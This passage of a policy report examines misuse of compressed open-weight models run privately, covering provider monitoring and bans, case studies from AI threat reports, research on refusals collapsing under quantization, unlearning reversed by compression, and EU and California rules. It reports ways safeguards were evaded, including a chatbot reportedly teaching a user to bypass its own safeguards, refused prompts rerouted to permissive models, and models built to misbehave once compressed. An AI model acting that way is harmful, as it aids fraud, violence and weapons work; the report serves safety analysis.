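The uncertain cases are long tasks that a slightly better small model might manage. Epoch AI or AISI could settle many of them by testing the best models that fit in 6, 32 and 128 GB every few months, in the compressed form people actually run. The tests should use private questions and include "The Last Ones", with a time limit of perhaps a week on the device itself. If the 32 GB model completed "The Last Ones" within a year of Mythos, Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months would hold for serious hacking too, and defenders would have little time after each advance. If it took two years, as Osman's forecast implies,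 defenders would have roughly twice as long.

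## What is lost when no provider can see how a model is used

A local model on a phone can already write fraudulent e-mails and false posts, or answer a few dangerous questions. No company has a record of these requests or can cut the user off, so society loses a chance to step in while someone is still preparing to do harm. It is hard to tell how much harm stepping in prevents today. In the cases AI companies have published, they stopped some operations early, but often the harm had already happened or the banned users soon came back.

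### What a host can do

The provider of a hosted model can see which account sent each request, and usually the internet address and time, so it can connect what someone asks today with what they asked last month. This history can help reveal harmful work, much of which consists of requests that look ordinary on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives translating text, modifying code and creating a website as examples, and says the company looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges.

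Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that had more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single conversation. A filter that checks one exchange at a time, like those Apple puts around its own model, would probably have let nearly all of these messages through.

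Once a provider suspects misuse, its investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes. Companies also share tips. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign posing as ordinary citizens after OpenAI reported that banned users had returned to its own service.

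A host can also correct a model after release, whether or not users want the change, but nobody can force a correction on a copy of Bonsai on a laptop. Anthropic, for example, added new filters for explosives and weapons development after finding several groups using Claude for weapons software.

Finally, a host can answer a lawful demand for records. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the requests it receives from governments. To get records of a local model's use, the police would need the device, and its owner may never have saved the conversations.

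### Three cases in which the host noticed

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister, an automated system flagged the account and staff reviewed it, but they did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by The Standard.

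The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police named the shooter. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) cites an American journalist who revealed some of the conversations and said the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

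OpenAI detected the chats early enough that a warning might have mattered, but detection did not prevent the attack, and nobody knows whether a call to the police would have. The records were still useful afterwards. OpenAI gave the police information after the attack, and its chief executive apologised for not doing so sooner, DW reported. British Columbia is suing the company over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). However, such records can be hard to obtain. In October 2026 The Canadian Press reported that the company was contesting a demand for documents by the province's privacy commissioner.

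The second case, from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), is a smear campaign. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

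The operation had little effect, but OpenAI's refusal was probably not the main reason. Most of the posts investigators found had no responses, and none of the videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI's main contribution was to reveal the operation, which it could do only because the user came back. If the company had closed the user's account right after the refusal, it might never have seen the progress report.

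In the third case, in May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a biology grant application. The application was for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help with vaccines or with weapons, and this project was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

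Anthropic banned the accounts and notified governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and later changed the service so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

### Harm stopped and harm recorded

Anthropic's other cases range from operations it caught very early to one that no longer needed Claude at all.

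| Operation | When Anthropic acted | What it found | Likely effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | At the pilot stage | No evidence of use of the later, more intrusive stages against real people | May have stopped harm |
| About 70 fake news sites, traced to a French advertising agency | After at least 8,913 articles | Little sign of real readers | Probably limited harm |
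| Hacking of European political groups, using stolen access to Claude | After about a month | Break-ins at 14 or more of 42 targets | Came after much of the harm |
| Guided-weapons programme in Yemen | After a test firing that seems to have failed | Simulation software that works without Claude | Perhaps a delay |
| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | After a consultant had built it | A finished system that runs on local models | None on the running system |

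Even the first row is uncertain, since the company behind the tool could have finished it with another model. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit, and says only that its discovery "may have prevented" a large attack. Security researchers can sometimes find such a tool without seeing the attacker's prompts, so this kind of defence does not depend entirely on a provider hosting the model.

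Hosts can also reduce harm without stopping anyone. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's stronger models had stricter filters, so all of these exchanges took place on its weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. A local model gives weaker help on dangerous subjects only if its developer trained it to.

A rough formula shows what these cases leave out:

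share of harm prevented by bans = share of users caught in time × share of those who then give up

If a host caught 40 percent of harmful users in time and a quarter of those caught gave up, bans would prevent 10 percent of the harm. These figures are invented, because nobody has published good estimates of either share. Threat reports are a poor guide to them because companies choose which cases to include, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel.

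### Where suspended users go

Many of the banned users in these reports returned to the same host or went to another one. OpenAI linked an influence operation on Claude to people it had already banned from ChatGPT. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The biology platform switched to another company's model for the requests that Claude refused.

Criminals also go to some trouble to use hosted models. Most attackers cannot build their own models and so rely on established services such as Gemini, according to Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of Google's findings from February 2026. The summary gives the example of Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a private, custom-built criminal AI but which ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source tools. In September, Google was still warning that attackers steal access to paid AI services (Mitchell,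 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

Criminals steal access to Claude even though anyone can download Qwen for free. The simplest explanation is that the strongest hosted models are still better at this work. But with stolen access, someone else also pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the account's real owner. The thefts are therefore only moderate evidence that criminals find local models too weak.

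There is some evidence of local use too:

- Mali's surveillance system can write a dossier on any phone number, drawing on data from about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant who built it with Claude removed the requirement for a warrant from that feature. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access but could not reach the local models that run the system.
- A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for jamming air defences also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it.
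- The user behind the campaign against Takaichi described Chinese police teams experimenting with their own copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm this.

Security researchers have also reported malicious software that uses a local model.

None of these examples clearly shows someone turning to a local model because of a ban. The Malian system was probably always meant to run on the agency's own computers, and the Chinese researcher used local and hosted models at the same time. The examples also involve governments or people close to them, who can afford large servers. None is known to involve a model compressed to one or two bits per weight.

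No one knows how often investigators find local models in ordinary crime. AI companies can't easily find out, because someone who uses only a local model never appears in their logs. All three examples came to light because the person also used Claude or ChatGPT. As Puri noted, victims and investigators rarely disclose which model an attacker used, and often they probably can't tell. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that local misuse is rare.

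### What others can still see

Most harmful plans eventually involve other people or physical things, and these leave signs whatever model the planner used. The table lists the main signs.

| Harm | Signs that remain | Earliest likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and romance scams | Adverts, messages, payments, victims' reports | The first advert or message |
| Disinformation | Groups of new accounts, matching posts | The first posts |
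| Attacks on computer networks | Scanning, unusual logins, data leaving the network | During the attack, if someone is watching |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Orders for DNA, chemicals and equipment | The first suspicious order |
| Threats and fake intimate images | The message or image, the victim's report | When the victim or someone else receives it |
| Violence by one person | Weapon purchases, remarks to other people | Sometimes nothing before the attack |
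| Surveillance by a government | Contracts, leaks, accounts from people it has targeted | Often after the first arrests |

Fraud still leaves good signs when no provider can see how a model is used. One scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia used paid social media adverts to attract Indonesian men, moved them to the messaging app Telegram, and collected money through bank transfers and digital wallets. An advertising platform or a bank could have intervened at several points without knowing anything about the model. In another scam, criminals posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. The FBI and a law firm they impersonated both issued public warnings.

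Social media companies may have more influence over disinformation than an AI provider does. A Russian-linked user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. Removing the large account would have reduced the disinformation's reach far more than refusing to write the post.

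When no provider hosts the model, what is lost is mainly the chance to see misuse being prepared. Anthropic notes that it may see an influence operation while people are still building it, whereas a social media company usually sees it only once the content is circulating. Anthropic loses sight of the operation when it goes live. Losing the early view may matter little for a slow campaign, but it matters more if the harm itself is the first public sign, as with a fake intimate image sent to a victim's classmates or a shooting by someone who confided only in a chatbot.

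A person trying to make a biological weapon could spend months asking a local model questions without anyone noticing, and would become visible only when they ordered something that a supplier checks. That may still be well before an attack, but a provider hosting the model could have noticed earlier.

Downloads are visible too, but they are weak evidence of what people intend to do with a model. Even if one in 10,000 of the monthly downloads of PrismML's main ternary file led to serious misuse, a list of that month's downloads would contain about 51 dangerous entries and 509,000 harmless ones. It would also miss anyone who got the file from a friend.

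### What monitoring misses, and whom it exposes

Providers miss a lot even when requests pass through their own machines. Claude helped with one Chinese surveillance operation over many sessions without any intervention. In two biology cases, the filters let work on venoms and toxins continue because the same research could produce medicines. Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep no record of their conversations, and the covert biology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests.

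Monitoring also failed to stop competitors from copying Claude. Anthropic says Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning, then trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on it. If Anthropic is right, Bonsai, a compressed Qwen3.6 that people can run privately on a phone, may get some of its abilities from Claude, whose use Anthropic was trying to monitor.

Besides the risk that a government demands their records, lawful users of a hosted model risk having their conversations passed to another company. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days. DeepSeek and Xiaomi also fed their users' conversations into Claude. The conversations from all three companies included names, e-mail addresses and company data, and many came through services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic's investigators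 could see this information, although the users had never chosen to share it with Anthropic. If these users had run a model locally, their conversations would not have been passed on.

Automated filters are also likely to flag the wrong people. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. A crude filter that flagged every conversation containing a scam message could therefore catch up to three potential victims for each criminal. Looking at behaviour over time reduces such mistakes, but the company must then keep and examine more of what everyone writes.

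The same difficulty affects warnings to the police. Lowering OpenAI's threshold, which looks too high after Tumbler Ridge, would also send officers to people who were writing fiction or describing violent thoughts they would never act on, and might discourage some of them from seeking help. To judge a threshold, the public would need to know how many accounts would be reported at each possible level, and how many of the people using them went on to hurt someone.

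### Following up suspended accounts

The most useful missing evidence is what people do after a ban. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers could take a sample like this and check how many of the people behind the accounts returned after one month, three months and a year. Payment details, internet addresses and reused code would help identify them. If OpenAI and Google joined in, the study could also detect people who moved from one provider to another.

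A host cannot tell when someone moves to a local model such as Bonsai, because that person looks the same to the host as someone who gives up. Police could help fill that gap by recording whether a seized phone or computer contains a language model, which one, and whether the suspect used it in the crime. They could also ask hosts about any earlier suspensions of the suspect. Even a few hundred such records from fraud and hacking cases would be far better evidence than the anecdotes available now.

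Hosts should also publish the time between a user's first harmful request and the ban, and say whether anyone had been hurt by then. If most bans came before the harm, and few banned users returned to any host or were found using a local model, monitoring would be preventing a lot of harm and losing it would be serious. If most were back within a week, local models would remove less protection than their critics fear, though investigators would still lose the records. Matching suspended users across companies would require sharing personal data, so an independent body should probably run the study and publish only totals.

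## Whether safeguards built into a model survive compression

When no provider monitors how a local model is used, the main remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Compression can weaken the effect of that training, make the model more cautious or change nothing, and ordinary ability tests don't show which has happened. At about 4 bits per weight, researchers studying models with up to 7 billion weights have found results ranging from a collapse in refusals to a modest increase. There appears to be no published test of how a 1-bit or ternary language model handles harmful requests.

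Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, so they do little to stop someone determined to misuse the model, compressed or not. Refusals matter more for people who would give up after a refusal, and for app makers who assume that the compressed model behaves like the original.

### Why refusals can change while test scores hold

A compression program is usually designed to keep the model's output on a sample of ordinary text close to the original's. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that this goal does not account for refusals. Their own sample was 128 passages from Wikipedia. Such text rarely contains a harmful request, so the program is not steered away from rounding errors that affect refusals.

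Whether a model refuses can also depend on a small difference in probability. Suppose a model has a 52 percent probability of starting its reply with a refusal and a 48 percent probability of starting with an answer. If it always picks the likelier option, it refuses. A rounding error that moves three percentage points from refusing to answering makes it answer instead, which changes the rest of the reply. The error would barely affect the score on a test that averages over thousands of words of ordinary text. The same error could also turn an answer to some other request into a refusal.

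Developers normally test the uncompressed model, but other people often make the compressed versions that run on phones and laptops, sometimes with a single command. Any tests Alibaba ran on Qwen3.6 27B, for example, would not show how Bonsai behaves. Researchers have shown that someone could design a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone else compresses it.

### Experiments at 4 and 8 bits

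In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods and measured how often each version complied with harmful instructions. The table gives the results for Llama when the sample text was harmless. AWQ needs no such text, so they tested it instead by making the model's word selection more random.

| Method | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
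|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 0.3% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| AWQ, with more random word choice | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that every method makes models less safe, and that lower precision makes them worse. But in the first three rows, going from the original to 8 bits added between 15 and 41 points, while going from 8 bits to 4 added less than two. All three of these methods also train the model further, and Chen and colleagues note that even slight extra training can weaken an uncompressed model's safeguards. Since rounding to 8 bits normally changes a model very little, the training probably did more of the damage. Testing a version with the same training and no rounding would have separated the two effects. This matters for Bonsai because PrismML's method also seems to involve further training.

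In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to 7 billion weights. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points although the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. The worst was a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, where refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8. A gain that large from compression is odd, and the score may be a loose guide to quality because it measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text.

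The risk varied greatly between formats. AWQ and GPTQ builds use 4 bits, and the other three are common formats for llama.cpp. The last column shows the largest change in refusals in either direction, as judged by another AI model.

| Format | Builds tested | Refusals fell while quality held | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
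| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

A change in refusals might be specific to compression, or any disturbance of the same size might cause it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this in November with three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. The experiment starts from the rounding error E, the difference between each rounded weight and the original weight W, and builds new versions of the model:

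tested weights = W + a × E

Setting a = 1 gives the 4-bit model. Setting a = −1 reverses the sign of every error without changing its size, and setting a to ½ or 2 halves or doubles the errors. Kaya also shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights or replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size.

Compression changed how two of the three models handled harmful requests, in opposite directions. In a test designed to make refusals as fragile as possible, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of 400 prompts written to get around refusals, down from 45.0 percent. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-4B showed no clear change.

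The random versions averaged close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the real errors appeared to reverse the effects, and larger errors produced larger effects. Compression therefore did more than add noise, but the direction of its effect depended on the particular errors in each build. Six random versions per model give only a rough estimate of the effect of noise, and Llama's ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

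Kaya also halved Llama's rounding errors. The model's ability to predict text barely changed, but it already complied 5.8 points less often. This supports Kadadekar's warning against skipping a safety test because of a good quality score.

### Where the results conflict

Chen and colleagues found large losses even at 8 bits. Kaya found no clear overall change at 8 bits in any model, although the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. The extra training in most of Chen's methods could explain why the two studies differ.

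The results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights conflict more directly. Kadadekar reports that its AWQ and GPTQ builds refused harmful requests 21 to 23 percentage points less often. Kaya's AWQ build showed no clear change, and the GPTQ build complied with harmful requests about 5 points less often. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used disguised ones, so the results may not be strictly comparable. They also made or obtained their builds separately, and two builds with the same label can contain different rounding errors. Both found little change with Q4_K_M.

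In its developer's own tests, the Beam model refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7 percent at 8 bits and 88.5 percent at 4 bits (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The developer found similar results across categories of harm and when the model could search the web. Compression to 4 bits can evidently leave refusals intact, but success with one build is weak evidence that another will do as well.

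### Compressing the working memory

Another kind of compression shrinks the KV cache, the model's working memory, instead of the weights. An iPhone running Bonsai needs this for long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this compression on eleven models, including Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights.

A 4-bit cache barely reduced the 72-billion-weight model's refusals, but a 2-bit cache eliminated most of them. In the smallest test, which had only 19 harmful requests, the model lost one refusal (5.3 percent) with the 4-bit cache and seventeen (89.5 percent) with the 2-bit one. On a larger set of 520 requests, the losses were 0.2 and 98.4 percent.

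The 2-bit result shows that compression damaged the model more than it made it comply with harmful requests. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 3.7 to about 9,900. In another test it could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing 96 percent of the harmless requests and answering 69 percent of the harmful ones it had previously refused.

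In Xu and colleagues' main example of a hidden failure, a 4-bit cache made Mistral-7B only slightly more permissive overall. The model stopped refusing 50 of the 520 requests, 15.2 percent of those it had refused before, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Someone who asks one of those 50 gets a harmful answer. But the model also started refusing 44 others, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1 to 61.9 percent.

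With a 4-bit cache, eight of the eleven models lost less than 6 percent of their refusals, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 90 percent and largely stopped working. PrismML recommends a 4-bit cache for Bonsai, which it calls nearly lossless, and hopes to store the cache's keys in fewer than 2 bits. That would need careful testing, because Xu and colleagues found that compressing the keys caused at least three quarters of the damage to refusals in eight of nine models. Only a quarter of Bonsai's layers keep a growing cache, which may make it more or less vulnerable to this damage.

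### What this suggests about 1-bit and ternary models

PrismML's page for the ternary Bonsai 27B lists 15 tests of ability and none of refusals. PrismML's overview of the Bonsai 2 family doesn't mention a safety test either. A phone owner who runs the 1-bit build with a compressed cache combines two kinds of compression, and nobody seems to have published a test of how the two together affect refusals.

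The closest evidence comes from Kadadekar's six Q2_K builds, which use more bits per weight than Bonsai. Kadadekar would have rejected three of them on safety grounds. Bonsai has more than three times as many weights as the largest of those models, which may help its safeguards survive compression. Kaya cites research by Park and others in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

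PrismML's conversion could have preserved or weakened the original model's refusals, depending on the training text. If the text included examples of the original model refusing, the low-bit weights may have relearned that behaviour. If it contained only ordinary text, mathematics and code, refusals may have faded, as they seem to have done in Chen's experiments. The 1-bit build's weaker scores on following instructions give some reason for concern, but they don't show whether it refuses too little or too much.

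### When compression restores removed knowledge

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. If it worked, the model would be unable to provide that knowledge even if it no longer refused requests. In October 2024, Zhang and others reported that ordinary compression could undo much of the unlearning. In their tests, models retained an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning, and 83 percent after they were then compressed to 4 bits. Wee and colleagues cite this result as evidence that compression can reverse changes made late in a model's development.

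Compression can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes the weights very little, so as not to damage the model's other abilities. Suppose a 4-bit format can store only multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, and the change is lost. An 8-bit format has steps sixteen times finer, so the two values would usually remain different.

Zhang and others proposed making larger changes to the parts of the model most closely connected with the unwanted knowledge. Larger changes are more likely to survive rounding, but they may damage useful abilities.

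Ternary weights have even coarser steps than 4-bit ones, so simple rounding could erase larger changes made by unlearning. But Bonsai's conversion seems to do more than round, and low-bit models also lose some facts, so the unlearned knowledge may or may not return. A developer who relies on unlearning would have to test the low-bit version itself.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

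Keeping the material out of the training text is a more durable approach. Rounding calculates the new weights from the old ones, so it can't add knowledge the model never had.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They filtered out text on subjects related to biological weapons, using a list of terms to flag documents and an AI classifier to check them. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models had little knowledge of the excluded subjects and resisted later attempts to train it into them with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed at least ten times sooner.

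These results are good evidence that filtering makes misuse of an open-weight model harder, and the reasoning should apply to a compressed model too. But a filtered model can still read and reason, so it can use dangerous information from a search tool or a folder of documents. The protection is strongest on a phone with no internet connection and no reference files. It is weaker on the kind of laptop described earlier, where a library of books makes up for the model's poor recall.

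Filtering also has to happen before the original training. PrismML can't filter the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3.6, and a company that trains a filtered model further while compressing it could accidentally reintroduce some of the removed material. Filtering isn't suited to preventing harms such as fraudulent e-mails and threats, because they don't require specialised knowledge, as biological weapons do, but only ordinary writing, which no developer would leave out of the training text.

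### Repairing refusals after compression

Whoever compresses a model can try to restore its refusals. Chen and colleagues use the original model to provide examples of safe answers, then train the compressed model to prefer those answers, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this brought compressed models back to about the original level of safety with little loss of usefulness.

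Wee and colleagues object that such repairs need specially chosen data and give back some of the savings from compression. They change the goal of the compression program instead:

loss = distance from the safety-trained model − 0.75 × distance from the base model

The base model is the version from before its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The program tries to keep the compressed model close to the trained version and far from the base model, so it favours rounding that preserves what the later training added. It measures the distance from the base model only on the 500 words or word parts where the base and trained versions differ most.

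On a multiple-choice safety test, the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 percent. Compressed to 4 bits, it scored 57.5 percent with the best existing method and 60.1 percent with a new one, which recovered about half the loss. The new method's gains for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B were under one point. The test measures whether a model can pick the safe answer, not whether it refuses. The new method also requires the base model's weights, which developers don't always publish.

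Repairing the key-value cache can take fewer resources. Xu and colleagues kept the cache for the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits and used 4 bits for the rest. This reduced the share of refusals lost from 90 to 2 percent and used 7 percent more cache memory. For Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache, using a separate scale for each group of 64 values reduced the share lost from 92 to 3 percent. Neither method worked for every model.

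Each of these repairs works only if the person compressing the model applies it. Someone else can publish an unrepaired version of the same model, and users may choose it because it is smaller or appeared first.

### Tests before release

A developer can't test every future build, but it can test its own model compressed in the most popular formats and publish the results, as Beam's developer did. It could also supply official compressed builds, which many people would probably use. The developer should test each build on the same requests as the original, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, to detect both missing and needless refusals.

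Small tests can mislead. If a share c of the verdicts differs between two builds and the test has n requests, the uncertainty in the change is roughly:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(c ÷ n)

In Kaya's main test, verdicts for Qwen2.5-3B differed on 18 percent of 562 requests, which gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Measuring a change to within 2 points would take about 1,800 requests. With 19 requests, the margin would be nearly 20 points.

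Kadadekar suggests screening builds for changes in the wording of refusals, since refusals from the failing builds tended to lose their standard opening phrases. The screen flagged all ten hidden failures and cleared 23 of 45 compressed builds. But Kadadekar designed it using those same builds, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

Developers could also check whether a model still detects danger before it replies. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) look for signs of concepts such as risk and illegality in the model's internal activity just after it reads a request. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request produces more of these signs than a harmless one that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 means the signs distinguish the two no better than chance. The check could show whether a model that answers dangerous requests has stopped detecting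 the danger or detects it and answers anyway.

This internal measure would not replace a test of actual replies. Kadadekar tried four others, and none reliably identified the dangerous builds. Kaya found that several builds changed internally in much the same way as Qwen2.5-3B but, unlike it, did not become more compliant.

For open weights, the release decision should still assume that someone will remove the refusals, as OpenAI did when it tested a copy of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made dangerous. Testing refusals in compressed builds is instead meant to protect people who use the model without modifying it. PrismML could do this for Bonsai with little time or equipment. With 128-token replies, the 1-bit build could answer Kaya's 562 requests on an iPhone in under two hours. If it reasoned for 5,000 tokens before each reply, the test would take three days on the phone or about 18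 hours on a laptop.

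## Whether existing rules reach a compressed model on a private device

The main AI laws in force in December 2026 place few duties on anyone who trains, compresses, distributes or uses a small open-weight model. The EU's AI Act requires some paperwork from the company that trained the original model. California's law on advanced AI requires nothing, because the model almost certainly took too little computation to train. If someone runs the model on a laptop to commit fraud, the law that mainly applies is the one against fraud.

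Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, a compressed version of Qwen3.8 27B, is a good test case. Alibaba published the original model in August 2026, and PrismML released the compressed version a month later. Hugging Face distributes the file, an app loads it, and a person uses it offline. The table shows what the two laws probably require of each party.

| Who | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, which trained the model | A copyright policy and a summary of the training content | Nothing |
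| PrismML, which compressed it | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Hugging Face, which hosts the file | Nothing under the rules on models | Nothing |
| The app's developer | Must tell users they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | Nothing |
| A private user | Nothing | Nothing |

### Estimating the training computation

Both laws depend heavily on how much computation a developer used for training. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives the number of weights but not the number of training tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, an earlier family of models. If Qwen3.8 27B had the same amount, which is only an assumption, the usual rule of thumb gives:

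6 × 27 billion weights × 36 trillion tokens ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This training compute is 58 percent of the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 6 percent of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold.

The rule of thumb may leave out part of the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count later training and the computation used to write private synthetic training text, including text the developer discards. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 95 billion for each token. If Alibaba used it to write such text, at two operations per weight, about 22 trillion tokens would bring the total to 10²⁵. That is a lot of text, so the model being trained is probably below the threshold,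 but not by a wide margin. The Commission can now demand that Alibaba disclose how much computation it used, which would settle the question.

### What the EU requires of Alibaba

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. As a guide, the Commission includes any model that generates language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. By the estimate above, Qwen3.8 27B took 58 times that. The rules apply to Alibaba even though it is a Chinese company, because uploading the model for public download counts as offering it in the EU.

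The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

| Duty | Does it apply to Qwen3.8 27B? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |
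| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and keep the model secure | Only if it poses "systemic risk" |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the model's design and information on how to use it, and let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. Qwen3.8 27B appears to meet these conditions. Alibaba plans to sell a hosted version with extra features, but the European Commission allows optional paid services.

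The safety duties in the last row apply to models with systemic risk, whether or not they are open-source. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, though its developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also add a model below this threshold, but only if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that standard to rise as the most advanced models improve. Models that stay a year behind them might therefore never meet the standard for ability, even after they become good enough to help someone commit a serious crime.

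The Commission might find it easier to designate a small model on the basis of its impact. The Act's criteria include a model's number of registered users, but people who run Bonsai offline don't register with anyone. If the Commission ever designated a small but widely downloaded model, its decision would show whether downloads can count instead.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask the developer to recall the model. A recall could stop official downloads in the EU but not remove existing copies.

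### When compression creates new duties

Under the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider, meaning the company responsible for it. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the modification must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Qwen3.8 27B, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 12 trillion tokens of further training, and PrismML is very unlikely to have used that much.

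But the guidelines set a different limit for a company that doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the limit falls to a third of 10²³ operations. PrismML would exceed that after training on about 206 billion tokens, a plausible amount for a thorough conversion. PrismML could therefore face more duties because Alibaba published less information. It could reply that anyone can estimate the original computation as above, but that estimate depends on a guess about how many tokens the original model was trained on.

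Even if existing rules applied to PrismML, it would have few duties. They would cover only its own changes, and because it publishes its model as open source, it would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the text it used for the conversion.

The rule matters more for larger models. Training Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model on the same 36 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold for systemic risk. A company that compressed it with less than a third of that computation would probably have no safety duties of its own. The Commission argues that the original developer can't foresee how a larger modification would change the risks. This implies that developers should account for smaller modifications, including compression, in their risk assessments.

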